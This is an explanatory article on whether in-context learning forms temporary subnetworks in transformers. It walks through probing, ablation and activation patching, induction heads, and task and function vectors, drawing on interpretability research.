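# Whether in-context learning forms temporary subnetworks in transformers

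## What a temporary subnetwork would be, and how one would find it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to take up a task from its prompt. For example, if someone types three countries with their capitals and then a fourth country, the model supplies the fourth capital without being retrained. Brown and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. *Nested Learning* (2025) restates their definition, in which the model uses knowledge from its initial training to infer and perform a new task from the context alone. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) defines the term much more broadly, counting any case where earlier context lowers a model's error on what comes next. A working definition between these two is a change in what a model does that comes from examples or text in its prompt, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed.

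If the weights stay fixed, something else has to change. One proposal is that the prompt creates a temporary subnetwork, a part of the model that performs the task for as long as the prompt lasts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use the more exact term "circuit" for such a part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, with components or representations as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. To show that a circuit produces a behaviour, researchers have to interfere with the circuit and see the behaviour change. It is less clear what "temporary" adds to this definition, and the answer depends on how a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, handles a prompt.

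### One prompt, layer by layer

Take a prompt of four lines:

```
France → Paris
Japan → Tokyo
Peru → Lima
Egypt →
```

This is a few-shot prompt with three worked examples. The last line alone is its zero-shot version, which is ambiguous because "Africa", "Cairo" and "Arabic" would all be reasonable continuations. The examples show which one fits. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) writes a task as a function g from inputs to outputs, and an n-shot prompt as the sequence (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁, where each yᵢ = g(xᵢ). The model has to produce g(xₙ₊₁). The separators are also part of the prompt, and the arrow after "Egypt" matters because the model makes its prediction there.

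The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every word, arrow and line break is one token, this prompt has 14. A table turns each token into a vector, and that vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out a normalisation step, one layer does this:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

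At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far, so one can speak of a single component's contribution.

Attn stands for a group of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At the final arrow, the head computes q·k/√d from the arrow's query q and the key k of each position up to and including the arrow, where d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. A softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the arrow. A head could therefore bring information about "Egypt" or the earlier pairs to the arrow.

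The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. According to Barez and colleagues, attention roughly routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final arrow into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Cairo" has the highest probability.

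The weights stay as training left them, whatever the prompt. The model computes everything else anew for each prompt: the activations (the residual stream and every other intermediate number), the attention patterns, and the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. After the model has written "Cairo", it can use the examples to compute the next token only through that cache. The phrase "temporary subnetwork" is not absurd, because the attention patterns determine which position passes information to which. The connections between positions therefore differ from prompt to prompt, even though the attention heads are the same.

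### Three readings of the claim

No prompt can add a head or alter a matrix, so the claim that a prompt forms a subnetwork needs some interpretation.

A temporary subnetwork may be a circuit that training has already built and that the prompt switches on. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, are candidates for such a circuit. Evidence for this interpretation would be a fixed set of heads that contributes little without examples and much with several, and whose removal destroys the ability to learn from examples. Stronger evidence would be that the same heads start working in a prompt without examples once an experimenter feeds them activations from a prompt with many. As examples accumulate, new heads might instead join the circuit, whole stages might start abruptly, or early contributors might drop out as the model shifts strategy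 (Wessel 2026, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*). Such changes would count against a stable circuit that the examples merely amplify, but they would not show that the prompt builds anything, since the new heads are also trained. The interpretation is wrong if the same components do the same work with and without the examples, or if no set of components recurs across prompts for the same task.

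Or the circuits may run in the same way under every prompt, and the prompt only leaves a state that they read. This state would be a pattern in the activations, for instance a vector at the final arrow that encodes "give the capital"; task vectors are proposed states of this kind. It would support this reading if an experimenter overwrote the state with one from a prompt about currencies and the model then answered "pound". Finding that a state varies neatly with the task but can be altered without affecting the answer would count against it. This reading overlaps with the idea of a switched-on circuit, since a state may well be what switches the circuit on. The two readings differ on whether a change of task changes which components contribute or what the same components carry.

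The boldest reading is that the prompt effectively changes the model's weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) argue that a pass through attention and an MLP with the context is mathematically equivalent to a pass without it in which the MLP's weights have received a small (low-rank) update. The real weights don't change. The update describes the context's effect and no longer applies once the context is removed. The equivalence alone is weak evidence for this reading, because for almost any change to a matrix's input vector, one can calculate a change to the matrix that would produce the same output from the original vector. The reading is more informative if the update behaves like learning, for example if the same update works for many queries and develops with each example as a known learning algorithm predicts. If every query needs its own update,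 describing the effect as a change in weights adds little to describing it as a change in activations.

The capitals prompt is a weak test here. Its three pairs do not include the capital of Egypt, so the model must have learned that in training, and the examples can only indicate which skill to apply. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) distinguishes such cases (its example is translating English to Spanish) from "real learning" in context, where a model infers a function from a large space of possibilities rather than from a fixed set of trained skills. Evidence about one kind of task may not apply to the other.

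### How long is temporary?

The word "transient" causes trouble of its own, because it can refer to at least four spans of time.

- From one token to the next. A representation of the task may be present at the arrow after "Egypt", absent at the following token, and back again at the next arrow.
- From one part of a conversation to another. A user asks for capitals and later turns to currencies. As long as the earlier text is still in the cache, a state that seems to have faded may be one that the model has stopped using and could use again.
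- After the prompt is gone. Once the software discards the cache and starts a new conversation, the model itself cannot differ, because its weights are the same as before. A test on this scale has to keep something back, such as a saved activation, part of the cache, or text that the model wrote under the influence of the examples.
- Over the course of training. Here the weights do change, and a circuit may appear in one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) and be missing from a later one.

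A circuit can be permanent on one timescale and temporary on another. For example, a circuit that survives to the end of training is permanent for users of the finished model, but it may be active for only one token at a time.

### Probing, and why readable information may do nothing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. To probe for the task, one would collect activations at the final arrow from prompts about capitals, currencies and languages, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) do this with linear classifiers at each layer and token, holding out a quarter of the data, to find where in the context the task can be identified.

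High accuracy does not prove that the information is present. Prompts about capitals are full of city names, so a probe might succeed by detecting cities. A flexible probe can also memorise labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes Hewitt and Liang's control for memorisation, which trains the same probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since it may have a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

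Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov attributes this to the probe and the model being trained separately, so that nothing ties the probe's success to the model's output. Suppose, for example, that one coordinate of the residual stream at the final arrow is 1 for capitals and 0 for currencies, but every later weight matrix has zeros where it would read that coordinate. The probe would score 100%, yet changing the coordinate would not affect the model's output. Something similar could easily happen in a real transformer, because whatever an early layer writes into the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

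Showing that a model uses information, rather than only represents it, requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) both warn that information a probe can decode may not affect the output. The second paper adds that an activation can drive the output even where a probe recovers little from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make separating represented from used information one of their principles for claims about mechanisms.

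### Interventions: ablation, patching and transfer

Ablation removes one or more components to see what the model can no longer do. The experimenter overwrites each component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If ablation lowers accuracy on capitals from 90% to 30%, the necessity score that Barez and colleagues propose is 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. Before concluding that the removed components are responsible for the task, one would want to check whether unrelated abilities suffered as much and whether removing the same number of random components does similar damage.

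Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of backup heads, which normally contribute little to the task but take over when another head fails, so performance drops less than it otherwise would. The same caution applies to amnesic probing, a narrower ablation that deletes only the direction w found by a probe. It replaces the activation h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. A drop in performance is evidence that the model used something along that direction, although the deletion may have damaged other information too. If performance does not drop, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

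Unlike ablation, which deletes activations, activation patching replaces them with activations from another prompt. The method uses two prompts and three runs (*PatchLens*, 2026). Here the source could be the capitals prompt, and the target could be a prompt that pairs the same countries with their currencies and also ends in "Egypt →". The experimenter runs the source and saves its activations, runs the target as a baseline, then runs the target again with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the saved one. If the output moves from "pound" towards "Cairo", that activation carries enough of the difference between the two tasks to affect the answer. A common measure is the share of the gap between the source and target scores, on a chosen metric, that the patch closes: (patched − target) / (source − target).

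The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for patching an activation from a working run into a broken one, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. "Noising" is patching from the broken run into the working one, which tests whether the activation is necessary. If the answer requires heads A and B together, denoising one head at a time misses both, because restoring one doesn't help while the other is still wrong. Noising either head breaks the answer, so it detects both. If either head is enough by itself, denoising detects both, but noising one at a time misses them because the other head still produces the answer.

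Patching can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. Comparing a capitals prompt with a currencies prompt, both about Egypt, locates information about the task but not the components that recognise Egypt, because both prompts use them. Comparing two capitals prompts, one about Egypt and one about Kenya, locates information about the country instead. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) cautions that results also depend on the metric and the method of corrupting the prompt, and *Information Flow Routes* (2024) stresses their dependence on the choice of prompt templates as a weakness. Even a clean effect shows only that a component matters, not what operation it performs, a distinction Hu and colleagues draw between causal relevance and causal role.

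Transfer to a zero-shot prompt is a form of patching in which the target has no examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes saving the activation at the last arrow of the few-shot prompt and writing it over the activation at the arrow in "Kenya →". One then checks whether the model outputs "Nairobi". Li and colleagues extract the vector from prompts with a dummy query, so that it cannot simply contain the answer, and choose the layer on a separate set of queries. They then compare accuracy on zero-shot prompts, with and without the vector, to few-shot accuracy. By the criterion in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), patched accuracy should be close to few-shot accuracy and higher than plain zero-shot accuracy.

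If the patch succeeds, an activation at a single token is enough to set the task, given the rest of the model. The model may still not depend on that activation in an ordinary few-shot prompt, where later layers can also reach the examples through attention. A failed patch is harder to interpret, because the information may be spread across several positions, such as the answers within the examples, and a patch at one position would miss it. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) examines this possibility.

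When a vector does transfer, Wessel's design uses ablation to test what acts on it. It injects the vector into a zero-shot prompt and then disables particular later heads. If the restored ability collapses, but survives when other heads are disabled, the vector was working as input to a trained circuit and could not replace it.

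## Induction heads: copying a pattern seen earlier in the prompt

The induction circuit is the best-known candidate for a trained circuit that a prompt switches on. If "apple bird" appeared earlier in the prompt, the circuit makes "bird" more likely after a later "apple". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found it in small attention-only transformers, but only in those with at least two layers. The circuit needs a second layer because a head has to find "bird" by the word before it, and an earlier layer must first record that word at the position of "bird".

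### How two heads copy a pattern

A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it, and records the preceding token in the residual stream at each position. An induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. When one matches, the head attends to the position holding that record, just after the token's earlier occurrence, and copies the token there to the output.

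The mathematics is easier to follow if one merges each head's four weight matrices into two products, as Elhage and colleagues do. The query-key product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines where the head attends. The output-value product W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it moves. Write eⱼ for the vector of the token at position j, and P for the output-value product of the previous-token head. Leaving out what other components add, the stream after that head is

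xⱼ = eⱼ + P eⱼ₋₁

The induction head at position i scores position j by xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ (ignoring the division by √d). Multiplying this out gives several terms, and the one that does the matching is

eᵢᵀ (W_QK P) eⱼ₋₁

This term compares the current token with the token at position j − 1 and does not depend on the token at j. If training has made W_QK P behave roughly like a positive multiple of the identity matrix on token vectors, the term is large when the two tokens are the same and near zero when they differ. Researchers call this K-composition because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output.

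An induction head copies by adding the sum of Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ over all positions j to the vector at position i. Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the vector at position j, and W_OV is the product of the head's output and value matrices. The model's last matrix, W_U, turns the result into scores for the vocabulary. In a copying head, W_U W_OV eⱼ raises the score of the token at position j, where eⱼ is that token's embedding. One sign of this is that the product has mostly positive eigenvalues, so it tends to map directions onto positive multiples of themselves.

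Take the prompt "apple bird milk apple", and suppose the match scores 5 and everything else 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | apple | bird | milk | apple |
| Recorded predecessor | none | apple | bird | milk |
| Score for the final "apple" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Position 2 receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98, of the attention, so the head copies "bird". With the prompt "apple milk bird apple", position 2 holds "milk", so the same heads copy "milk". With "milk apple bird apple", the match moves to position 3 and the head copies "bird" from there, so the route changes but the heads and their weights do not.

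In a long prompt with 999 other positions scoring 0, a match with a score of 5 would get only 13% of the attention. It would need a score of nearly 11 to get back to 98%. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge more slowly during training when contexts are longer, and this effect may be part of the reason.

If the current token has occurred several times before, the attention splits between the matches. After two cases of "apple bird" and one of "apple milk", about two thirds of it goes to "bird" and one third to "milk", matching how often each followed "apple" in the prompt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes such a "statistical induction head" in a small transformer that predicts the next state of a random sequence. The traced circuit runs from the first attention layer through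 an MLP to the queries and keys of the second attention layer, then through another MLP to the output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of another wiring in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In this version, the earlier head finds the previous "apple" and copies its position rather than its neighbour. The later head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Because the weights of large models with MLPs are much harder to analyse, the paper defines induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's last occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying).

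### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models over the course of training and gave six arguments, which differ a lot in strength:

| Evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same stretch of training | Correlation | Two layers and up, to 13 billion parameters |
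| An architecture that makes the heads easier to form brings in-context learning forward | Intervention on the design | One and two layers |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Ablation | Up to six layers |
| Some of the heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | 13 billion parameters |
| The weights explain how the heads match and copy | Reverse engineering | Two layers, no MLPs |
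| Small and large models look alike on the measurements | Extrapolation | Large models |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

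The changes in individual predictions, including the mistakes, look like the effects of a copying circuit. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Still, two things that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so the timing is less precise for those models.

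The change of architecture is better evidence. It mixes each key with the key of the position before:

kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The mixing puts the preceding token directly into the key, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This shows that the one-layer models had been missing access to the preceding token, though larger models may also have other mechanisms.

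Olsson and colleagues got their strongest results from ablation. In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, by their measure. Removing the heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism, since attention and MLPs may interact. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

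Later work on models with MLPs supports the caution. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the strongest induction head hurt in-context copying, but in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, removing the MLP in the same layer changed the copying score more (2.16 versus 1.41). Removing a whole MLP is a much bigger intervention than removing one head, so the comparison doesn't rank the two fairly, but it does rule out treating the head as the whole circuit.

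For the 13-billion-parameter model, the evidence is a few examples of what particular heads appear to do. One head that passes the random-copying test also attends from a word in a German sentence to the matching place in the English and French versions. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, even though researchers identified it by its copying of random tokens. But nobody removed it to see whether the model needed it.

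### How the circuit forms in training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a much simpler case to find out why the heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labelled images, followed by a third image of the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not succeed by memorising them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the context and was right half the time. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

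Several heads ended up doing the same job. When Singh and colleagues removed the strongest induction head, Head 3, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. When they removed all the second-layer heads except Head 3, accuracy was also about 98%. The first test alone would therefore understate the role of Head 3, which can do nearly the whole task by itself. The layer below had three previous-token heads, which fed the induction heads in a many-to-many arrangement. Each second-layer head could also learn the task, though more slowly, when it was the only one active throughout training. The finished model therefore contains an induction circuit, but that circuit didn't have to consist of one particular set of heads.

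To study the timing, they fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. An example with three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should be 1, illustrates the reasoning. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², the gradient descent update to a is proportional to (1 − abc)·bc. When all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, so the loss barely changes for a long time. As the numbers grow, each one speeds up the others, and the loss suddenly drops. If b and c are already 1, the value is 0.9 from the start and a rises smoothly.

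Singh and colleagues separate the induction circuit into three parts: recording the previous token, matching the current token against those records, and copying the result. Each part is of little use without the other two, and learning became much smoother when the model had only one left to learn. The circuit can therefore appear suddenly even if no single part does. More image classes slowed the learning of matching, while more labels slowed the learning of copying.

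The two kinds of head do form together in another small model. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports almost no sign of either at training step 120. By step 200, after the loss had dropped, first-layer heads attended to the previous token and second-layer heads attended to the token after the match.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the question in language models with MLPs. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points per size. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly but at unpredictable times. Some of the smaller models never acquired it, but all ten models did at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

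Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it, without changing its weights. The earlier checkpoint could then do most of the task. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the task needed both. This suggests that much of what the earlier checkpoint lacked was the right attention patterns, and that the rest of the model could already use the information they moved. But they chose the 16 heads based on their effect on the same prompt, so the recovery may look somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

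### From copying tokens to copying meanings

Copying the next token doesn't obviously help a model name the capitals of countries or translate. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argued that falling loss over a long text does not explain few-shot learning, and looked for heads that use relations between words. For example, if a text says that a pen is for writing, such a head attends to "pen" and raises the score of "writing" instead of "pen".

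They measured this in InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, using scientific abstracts with annotated relations. For each head, they took the total probability it adds to words already in the text and calculated the share that goes to the related word. They found about 5 to 15 heads for each of seven relations, such as "part of" and "used for". These heads mostly emerged at around 4 billion tokens of training, when the model also began to find the rule behind examples in the prompt. It had learned to follow the examples' format earlier, at about 1.6 billion tokens. This link is a correlation, like the one from 2022, and has the same weakness.

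*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives causal evidence for a related distinction between heads that copy single tokens and heads that copy whole words. Models often split a word into several tokens, such as "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to be repeated, a head that copies single tokens should help the model predict "w", while a head that copies whole words should already help it predict "ax", the token after that.

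To distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, Feucht and colleagues patched one head at a time. Their source prompt contained a string of random tokens, then a word, then the same string again. In the target prompt, they replaced the earlier string and word with other tokens so there was nothing to copy. They saved each head's output just before the word would repeat, patched it into the target, and measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose. The average rise over 1,024 names and phrases was the head's concept-copying score. For token copying, they used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the very next token. In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest-scoring heads for token copying and concept copying were mostly different. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, and concept heads attended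 to the end of the next word.

Ablation then separated the two routes. The test prompts listed ten words and then began a second list with, for example, their translations. Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages over random text. In Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta, the results were:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
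| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because the other route can also copy them. Each ablation spares what the other destroys, so this pattern is much harder to explain by general damage than a drop on one task would be. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The division is also imperfect, since a few heads attend to both the next token and the end of the word, and some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had worked as token heads earlier in training.

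Removing 32 token heads made the models paraphrase text they would normally copy. Llama-3-8b, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote a one-line version that did the same thing. The concept heads seem to carry something close to meaning that is not tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b from a prompt for translating Spanish into Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, changed the output language but not the word being translated.

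### What this means for the three readings

Induction heads fit the view that the prompt switches on a trained circuit, although "switches on" is slightly misleading because the heads compute queries, keys and values for every token of every prompt. When nothing in the prompt repeats, no key closely matches the query, and the head has nothing useful to copy. When something repeats, the same calculation produces a strong match for the head to copy from. In the simplest models, researchers can identify the circuit from the weights before running any prompt, so the prompt cannot have built it.

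It is equally accurate here to say that the prompt leaves a state for fixed circuits to use, namely the records of previous tokens. Later tokens can access these records through the key-value cache for as long as the earlier text remains available, whereas the strong connection from "apple" to "bird" may last for a single token. The records list which token followed which and need not summarize the task. The results of Feucht and colleagues also show why it is hard to choose between the two readings. Changing a word changes what the same concept heads carry, while switching from translating to copying nonsense changes which heads the model needs.

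A temporary change of weights is a possible description too. Without the softmax, the induction head's output for a query q would be the sum of vⱼ(kⱼ·q) over all positions, which equals Mq with

M = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

For "apple bird milk", M would be a matrix that turns "apple" into "bird" and "bird" into "milk". Each new token would add one term, and the same matrix would serve every query, as an effective weight update should. But real heads have a softmax whose normalisation depends on the query, so no single M reproduces them exactly. M would also store only pairs from the prompt, so unlike a rule learned from the examples, it could not answer a query that matched none of those pairs.

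## Task vectors and function vectors: a task summarised in one activation

Copying alone cannot complete the capitals prompt, because its examples do not mention Egypt. The model has to infer from three pairs that the task is to name capitals, and then do that for a new country. In 2023, two groups reported that a single vector can carry the inferred task. If an experimenter takes this vector from the model's activations on a prompt with examples and inserts it while the model processes a prompt without any, the model often does the task.

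### Extracting a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model's handling of a few-shot prompt splits into two steps. Write S for the examples, x for the query and T for the model. Their hypothesis is

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The first step, A, computes a vector θ from the examples, independently of the query. The second step, f, computes the answer from θ and the query, without further access to the examples. Nothing in the architecture guarantees this split, because every layer can attend to both the examples and the query. Hendel and colleagues therefore imposed it by transferring θ to a zero-shot prompt:

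1. Run a few-shot prompt that ends with a dummy query, such as "Chile →", and save the residual-stream vector at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
2. Run the real query alone, such as "Kenya →", with θ in place of the arrow's own vector at layer L.
3. Keep the value of L that works best on a separate set of queries.

Blocking attention to the query, instead of using a dummy, worked poorly.

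The experiments covered 18 simple tasks with single-token answers, including translation, plurals and capitals, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The two-step version kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, whereas the models reached only 10–20% with neither examples nor vector. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in every model.

A second experiment tested what happens when the examples remain available. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task but injected the vector of another:

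| Task in the examples | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the first task, no injection | Accuracy on the second task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The later layers could have recovered the original task from the examples, but they mostly followed the vector. This is stronger evidence than the transfer to an empty prompt, where the vector is the only information about the task. But the test covers only three pairs of tasks, and a model that follows an injected vector does not necessarily depend on a single vector in normal use.

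The vectors also seem to carry information about their tasks. Vectors from different examples of the same task clustered together. When Hendel and colleagues converted a French-to-English vector into vocabulary scores, "English" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, although the word did not occur in the prompt.

### Building a function vector from selected heads

Much of what the residual stream holds at the arrow may have nothing to do with the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring in the task information:

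1. Run the model on many few-shot prompts for task t that it answers correctly. For each head h, average its output at the last token. Call the average ā_h^t.
2. Make corrupted prompts p̃ by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that France might go with Lima.
3. Run each corrupted prompt with one head's output replaced by ā_h^t, and record how much the probability of the correct answer y rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

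 CIE(h | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_h := ā_h^t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

4. Average this effect over the corrupted prompts P̃_t of each task and over all tasks 𝒯, which gives the average indirect effect:

 AIE(h) = (1/|𝒯|) Σ_t (1/|P̃_t|) Σ_p̃ CIE(h | p̃)

5. Take the set H of heads with the highest average indirect effect, and add up their average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector:

 v_t = Σ_{h∈H} ā_h^t

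6. Add v_t to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, H contains 10 of the 448 heads. The selection averages over tasks, so the same ten heads supply the vectors for capitals and antonyms, but their outputs differ between the two tasks.

Todd and colleagues studied more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. The average accuracies on those six were:

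| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model gets right with ten examples, so the vector's 57.5% is a little over half of what the examples achieve. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% without examples and Llama 2 74.2%. The vector works much better with shuffled examples, probably because these still show the format and kind of answer wanted.

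Selecting heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream, accuracy without examples rose only to 9.5%. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 67.7% of the time with the antonym vector and 0.3% without it.

The vector's effect dropped sharply when it was added in the late layers. If it only raised the scores of suitable answer words, it should work there too. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the layers that follow. A late addition may also fail simply because the model has already computed a different answer, which the addition does not erase.

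### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The heads that supply function vectors attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads behave similarly, so the two kinds of head could easily be the same. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score measures prefix matching, the attention pattern typical of an induction head, on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. The function-vector score is the average indirect effect. They treated the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. In seven models the two sets had no head in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. But a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for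 induction, and vice versa.

This correlation complicates ablation, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads and function-vector heads twice each, the second time sparing any that were also among the top heads of the other type. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They calculated the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks to avoid choosing heads based on the test tasks.

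| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Large drop, and the gap to the induction ablation widens with model size |
| Induction heads, overlap included | Smaller drop, but worse than removing random heads |
| Function-vector heads, top induction heads spared | Still a large drop |
| Induction heads, top function-vector heads spared | Little effect, and about the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |

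In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

These results appear to contradict the 2022 work of Olsson and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures. The 2022 measure compares a model's loss early and late in a text. When Yin and Steinhardt used it, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in their models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models got larger. So induction heads help a model use a long text, while function-vector heads help it pick up a task from examples.

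The comparison is not quite even, however, because Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by where the heads attend, and function-vector heads by how much they improve few-shot answers. This makes it less surprising that function-vector heads matter for few-shot answers on other tasks. The stronger result is that, in larger models, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

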